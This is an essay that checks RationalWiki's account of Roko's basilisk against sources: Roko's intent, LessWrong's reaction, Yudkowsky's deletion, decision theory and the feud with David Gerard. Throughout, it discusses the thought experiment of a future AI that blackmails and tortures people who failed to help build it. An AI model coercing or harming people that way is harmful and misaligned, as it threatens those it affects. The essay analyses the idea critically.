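In 2018 the basilisk became celebrity news, when Elon Musk contacted Grimes about the "Rococo Basilisk" pun. Grimes said he was the first person in three years to understand the joke in her video. If that is true, the basilisk was still fairly obscure outside technology and science-fiction circles, even after Slate and xkcd had mentioned it. News sites now had to explain it to people who were mainly interested in the couple. The Conversation, for instance, explained Newcomb's paradox to its readers. Later that year Grimes released "We Appreciate Power", with an announcement joking that future AI overlords would be less likely to delete the offspring of anyone who listened to the song.

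The basilisk received renewed attention in 2025. "Plaything", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, alluded to it, and the New York Times reported that it had preoccupied Ziz LaSota, the central figure of the Zizians, a small group that the authorities have linked to several killings. LaSota had blogged about coming to expect torture by "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" as a result of trying to save the world. LaSota had moved in the same rationalist circles as LessWrong's users and could have learned of the basilisk there. Neither the episode nor LaSota's fear has any known connection with RationalWiki.

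## How accurate is the article?

RationalWiki's quotations are mostly reliable. The passages that *Roko's basilisk* quotes from Roko's post match the text on LessWrong's wiki, and readers can check much of the rest against the copies that RationalWiki kept. The editors' summaries are less exact. For instance, they write that some donors to the Singularity Institute (SIAI) had partners who threatened to leave them for giving away too much money. The quotation in their footnote concerns one person, whose partner wanted less involvement in the movement, and the editors concede there that it "does not mention money". The more serious complaints about the article also concern its account of what people meant.

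### What Roko wanted

In October 2015, RationalWiki's introduction called the basilisk "an argument used" to win converts and donations. Rob Bensinger complained that month that this reversed Roko's purpose. He said Roko was arguing against building an AI based on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the goal Yudkowsky had proposed.

The discussion under the original post supports Bensinger. When a commenter predicted that threats of torture would produce an angry mob instead of donations, Roko replied, "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He wanted to replace CEV with a goal that would not let an AI threaten people trying to reduce existential risk.

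Bensinger thinks the mistake comes from confusing "P implies Q" with "P, therefore Q". Roko argued that if CEV is a good goal for an AI (P), then an AI should punish people who donate too little (Q). Anyone who is sure of P then has to accept Q and may decide to donate, but anyone who finds Q monstrous can conclude that P is false, which is roughly what Roko did. Bensinger thinks the difference matters because trying to extort money with a bad argument is much worse than owning a blog where someone else once posted one.

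Bensinger's own version is slightly oversimplified. Roko called for a change to CEV in a comment, while in the post itself he proposed that donors could escape punishment by committing any lottery winnings to AI research. A donor who followed this advice would have been making a promise because of the threat. Bensinger also admitted to a reader that it made little sense for Roko to publicise a threat that endangered only people who had heard of it, unless Roko didn't take it very seriously.

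The softened 2021 version was fairer to Roko. The editors wrote that he was partly trying to point out a possible flaw in CEV, and they quoted his comment about changing it. But they still wrote in the introduction that the basilisk "suggests" people should accept these ideas about AI or help pay for it. Someone who read only the introduction would have misunderstood Roko.

Bensinger also accused RationalWiki of starting a citogenesis, in which the press repeats an unsourced wiki claim and people then cite it as established. He pointed out that the editors had never given an example of anyone using the basilisk to raise money. The website Outer Places nevertheless reported that Roko had claimed "we should all be working to appease an omnipotent AI". The error may well have spread from RationalWiki, but the writer could also have misread Roko's post, which is hard to follow.

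There is no sign that RationalWiki took the last step of citogenesis, which is to cite reports that repeated its claim as support for that claim. The 2021 article's references include neither Outer Places nor Business Insider, Bensinger's other example.

Other parts of the story became distorted independently of RationalWiki. Roko had mentioned one person with nightmares. The Observer later reported a rumour that a reader had suffered a nervous breakdown, and Wikipedia's page on LessWrong at one point said Yudkowsky had made a similar claim about several readers. None of the three sources cited by Wikipedia's editors supported this.

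### What LessWrong's users believed

The anonymous editor who first described the affair on RationalWiki assured readers that LessWrong's users "really do believe that". Later editors were more careful, well before Bensinger complained. The MetaFilter post *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* closely follows RationalWiki's article as it stood in June 2014, and it already reports that Yudkowsky thought the basilisk would not work.

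The 2021 article's main criticism is that LessWrong advocates almost all of the basilisk's premises. This is defensible, but it makes LessWrong sound closer to accepting the argument than it was. One false premise is enough to make the argument fail, and Yudkowsky rejected several important ones. He denied that a benevolent AI would torture people for not helping it, and that rational agents give in to blackmail. He also thought nobody knew enough about a future AI for the threat to work. The article quotes him on each of these points, so a careful reader could see how much of the argument he rejected.

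Some people did take the basilisk seriously. Michael Anissimov, SIAI's former advocacy director, wrote in 2013 that people were "being foolish by not taking the basilisk idea seriously", which also suggests that most of the people he had in mind didn't take it seriously.

The editors' other evidence is thin. They say that some LessWrong users tried to work out how to erase all evidence of themselves, but their footnote consists of the word "Really" and one link. They also say that commenters found Roko's reasoning so compelling that they expected extra punishment for having read it. They give no source for this claim, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the comments were full of refutations.

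Two LessWrong users estimated, without counting, how many people took the basilisk seriously. Gwern, a long-standing user, thought that only a few others took it very seriously. The other, anon85, told Bensinger that essentially nobody accepted Roko's argument as he presented it, but that many people thought something along those lines was plausible. Even *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, by a blogger who calls RationalWiki "the definitive source", says it is not clear how seriously LessWrong took the idea.

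The best figures come from a 2016 survey of LessWrong's "diaspora", which included many people who had moved on to other sites. The survey asked respondents whether they had ever felt any sort of anxiety about the basilisk. Of the 1,606 people who answered, 142 (8.8%) said yes, 189 (11.8%) said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 1,275 (79.4%) said no.

The article admits that the participants were self-selected, but still concludes that the survey shows "non-negligible ongoing concern". The survey asked whether people had *ever* been anxious, so someone who was anxious for one night in 2010 should have answered yes. Nor does a yes show that someone believed in the basilisk, since the article itself describes people who are distressed by the idea even though they consider it silly. The self-selection could have biased the result in either direction, because the people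 most upset by the basilisk may have left the community, as Roko did, or may have been especially keen to answer.

### Why Yudkowsky deleted the post

Yudkowsky gave his fullest explanation on Reddit in 2014. He wrote that it had never occurred to him that Roko might be right about CEV. He was shocked that Roko, thinking he had found an idea that would make future AIs torture people, had promptly published it. Yudkowsky feared that "some unknown variant" might work even if Roko's version did not. He saw no reason to leave the post up, because he thought nobody would benefit from reading about any version. He compared Roko to the villains of "BLIT", who spray-paint a deadly image on walls. He also regretted shouting, because it had made people think he agreed with Roko.

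Most of this fits the doubts he had expressed in 2010. But he did not mention unknown variants in his reply that year. He wrote that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things", which sounds like a worry about this particular post. In his deletion notice he wrote only that he hoped the post was false, so he had not ruled out that some of it was true. He probably dismissed the part about a benevolent AI at once but was unsure about blackmail by other AIs, and his later account probably makes his thinking sound more orderly than it was.

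Some LessWrong users were more sceptical. V_V argued that Yudkowsky thought the argument could be repaired and was "genuinely scared by it". Bensinger replied that V_V had mistaken a line of Roko's for one of Yudkowsky's, and that Yudkowsky openly admitted to worrying that some argument of this type might work. A user called Jiro wrote in *Todays xkcd* that Yudkowsky denied the exact version that caused the trouble but accepted the basilisk "in principle". Jiro and Bensinger disagree more about whether fearing unknown variants counts as taking the basilisk seriously than about the facts.

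The article quotes part of Yudkowsky's 2010 reply but omits the sentence in which he doubted that anyone knew the necessary detail. This makes him look more frightened than the full text does. The article links to a screenshot of the reply, but few readers are likely to open it.

RationalWiki's companion page, *LessWrong*, is less accurate. Its editors write that users had told Yudkowsky of nightmares "prompted by the post". But in his reply, Yudkowsky was quoting Roko about the nightmares of one person at SIAI, which came before the post. In his deletion notice, he mentions psychological damage to some readers, but not nightmares or how he had heard about the damage.

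The editors also complain on that page that Yudkowsky censored the discussion instead of explaining what was wrong with the idea. This was fair until 2014, when he wrote that a blackmailing AI would much prefer people to believe its threat without using any resources to carry it out, so its victims would need very strong evidence that it was not bluffing. He said he was withholding some further objections in case somebody found a way around this one, which might not have reassured a worried reader.

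### Utilitarianism and real AI

RationalWiki's editors write that LessWrong "accepts arithmetical utilitarianism as true". Their main evidence is Yudkowsky's 2007 essay "Torture vs. Dust Specks", which compares torturing one person for 50 years with putting a speck of dust in the eyes of an unimaginably large number of people. In a comment, Yudkowsky wrote that torture was "the obvious option". The editors are right that he was willing to add up harms in this way, but they don't show how many other users agreed. Alexander Kruel, who later defended the basilisk article, had earlier complained that RationalWiki's page on LessWrong lumped the forum's members together.

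The editors then wrongly say that this is "not standard philosophical utilitarianism". Standard utilitarianism does add up gains and losses across people, and a well-known objection to it is that it can require sacrificing one person for many. The editors also use the dust specks to illustrate multiplying tiny probabilities by huge outcomes, but the example involves no tiny probabilities, because everyone is certain to get a speck.

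RationalWiki's article is better supported when it says that SIAI used to claim eight lives saved per dollar. It quotes a talk that gives a figure of about 800 lives per $100. Luke Muehlhauser of SIAI objected that RationalWiki had taken this out of context, and the article reports his objection and links to the transcript. It also reports that Anna Salamon of SIAI later lowered the estimate but still thought it high.

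The editors give no source for their claim that developers of real AI tend to use "minimax" or something similar. A minimax program chooses the action whose worst possible result is least bad. This makes sense in chess, where the opponent is trying to produce that worst result. But by 2021 most AI researchers were training neural networks, usually to reduce their average error or to maximise their expected reward. Maximising expected reward is much closer to the "utility maximisation" that the editors contrast with real AI.

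The article also says that minimax is unlikely to recommend torture. That depends on what the program counts as a loss, and minimax would make the basilisk more frightening. Minimax ignores how likely each outcome is, so a donor who uses it and considers only Roko's AI should pay however improbable that AI is, because being tortured is worse than being poor.

### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky's angriest complaint in 2014 was about RationalWiki's claim that, in timeless decision theory (TDT), punishing a copy of you counts as punishing you. He called this "either malicious or willfully ignorant", because TDT includes no claim about whether a copy is you.

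He was right about the theory. A decision theory is a method for choosing actions that serve your goals, and it doesn't determine what those goals are. Under TDT, someone who doesn't care about copies still has a reason to take one box in Newcomb's problem, because Omega's prediction depends on the same reasoning as the choice.

Kruel had defended the sentence by quoting Roko, but a user called Document replied in *Todays xkcd* that Kruel had misread the passage. TobyBartels, another user, agreed that RationalWiki's editors had made an error but was not convinced that it was malicious. This seems the fairest judgement, because LessWrong's users often discussed TDT alongside simulated copies, and an outsider could easily have confused the two. By 2021 the editors had removed the sentence and were explaining TDT and personal identity in separate sections.

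In the newer explanation, the editors say that an agent following TDT makes "a firm pre-commitment to plans of action", but the theory doesn't require any earlier promise. The agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure, which is also how LessWrong's page *Timeless Decision Theory* sums up the theory. Someone following TDT who had never heard of Newcomb's problem before seeing the boxes would still take only one. But a follower of causal decision theory would benefit from a binding promise made before Omega's prediction, because without one they would take both boxes.

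Another RationalWiki article, *LessWrong*, gets this right. It compares an agent and its simulation to a calculator and its copy, which give the same answer because they carry out the same calculation.

The editors were also right that Yudkowsky's paper on TDT contained no finished theory. But by 2021 he and Nate Soares had replaced TDT with functional decision theory, which the article does not mention. They had trouble persuading academics of the new theory. A philosopher who refereed their paper explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the paper still had serious problems after one round of revisions, and that the journal rejected it. The referee thought the theory was wrong but had recommended letting them revise the paper again.

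### The quarrel over good faith

Yudkowsky thought RationalWiki's editors were more than careless. He had complained before that they mistook a photoshopped picture of one of his slides for a real one. After the xkcd comic, he posted a long attack on the wiki on Reddit. A moderator removed it and told him to keep his "personal vendetta" out of the forum. RationalWiki's editors added a footnote with a remark by Alexander Wales, a LessWrong user, that it took little knowledge of public relations to see that the attack was a bad idea.

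Yudkowsky made it easy for critics to portray him as intolerant. A member of LessWrong's Facebook group complained in *Todays xkcd* that Yudkowsky had banned several people without warning after they discussed Slate's article on the basilisk. Yudkowsky replied that he had been removing everyone who made "stupid comments", not only people who mocked the basilisk.

RationalWiki's *LessWrong* describes a critic who asked how to stop LessWrong users from harassing him. Yudkowsky suggested that he add a notice to every post on his blog saying, among other things, that Yudkowsky was "a decent and honest person with no ill intent". This suggestion is hard to read sympathetically, but the accusation of harassment is tagged "citation needed".

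In Eruditorum Press' *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Elizabeth Sandifer calls Gerard the "primary author" of the basilisk article. This is better evidence than edit counts that he was responsible for much of it, though it does not show who wrote any particular sentence. Gerard had helped to edit Sandifer's book, and as his friend and collaborator she had no obvious reason to exaggerate his role.

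The article is mistaken about Roko's aim, which Roko made clear in July 2010 when he answered the pitchfork comment by "Gerard". If that commenter was David Gerard, he had less excuse for the mistake, but it was probably someone else. TracingWoodgrains, who went through thousands of David Gerard's comments on LessWrong, dates his first posts to October 2010 and says that he has almost always used his own name online. Either way, RationalWiki kept a copy of the thread, so David Gerard and the other editors could have read Roko's answer.

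TracingWoodgrains, who wrote a profile of Gerard, thinks Gerard set out to damage LessWrong's reputation, partly by associating it with neoreaction. In *reliable sources the story of david gerard*, a commenter objected that the profile understates the real connection between the two. Several readers on LessWrong, where Gerard had few friends left, thought the profile speculated too much about his psychology. One, who had found Gerard baffling in online conversations between 2016 and 2018, was just as baffled after reading it. TracingWoodgrains replied that he had documented his facts and marked his opinions as opinions, and that he needed a good story to make people care about old wiki edits. That is a reasonable defence of his facts, but it doesn't make his account of Gerard's motives more certain.

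Gerard declined to comment for the profile, writing, "I can't see this as any sort of productive use of my time, sorry." His older writing gives some idea of how he saw this kind of work. In the 1990s he campaigned against Scientology, work he described as "part of basic social hygiene" and compared to cleaning the toilet. If he felt the same way about LessWrong, he could have been sincere and still written about it unfairly.

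Gerard also seems to have exaggerated more on RationalWiki than elsewhere. He wrote there of the Huffington Post that "the truth is not in them", but told Wikipedia's editors that it was "a perfectly normal" news organisation. TracingWoodgrains treats this as a double standard. It could also mean that Gerard did not expect readers to take RationalWiki's insults literally, although many people who looked up the basilisk there would have had no way of knowing that.
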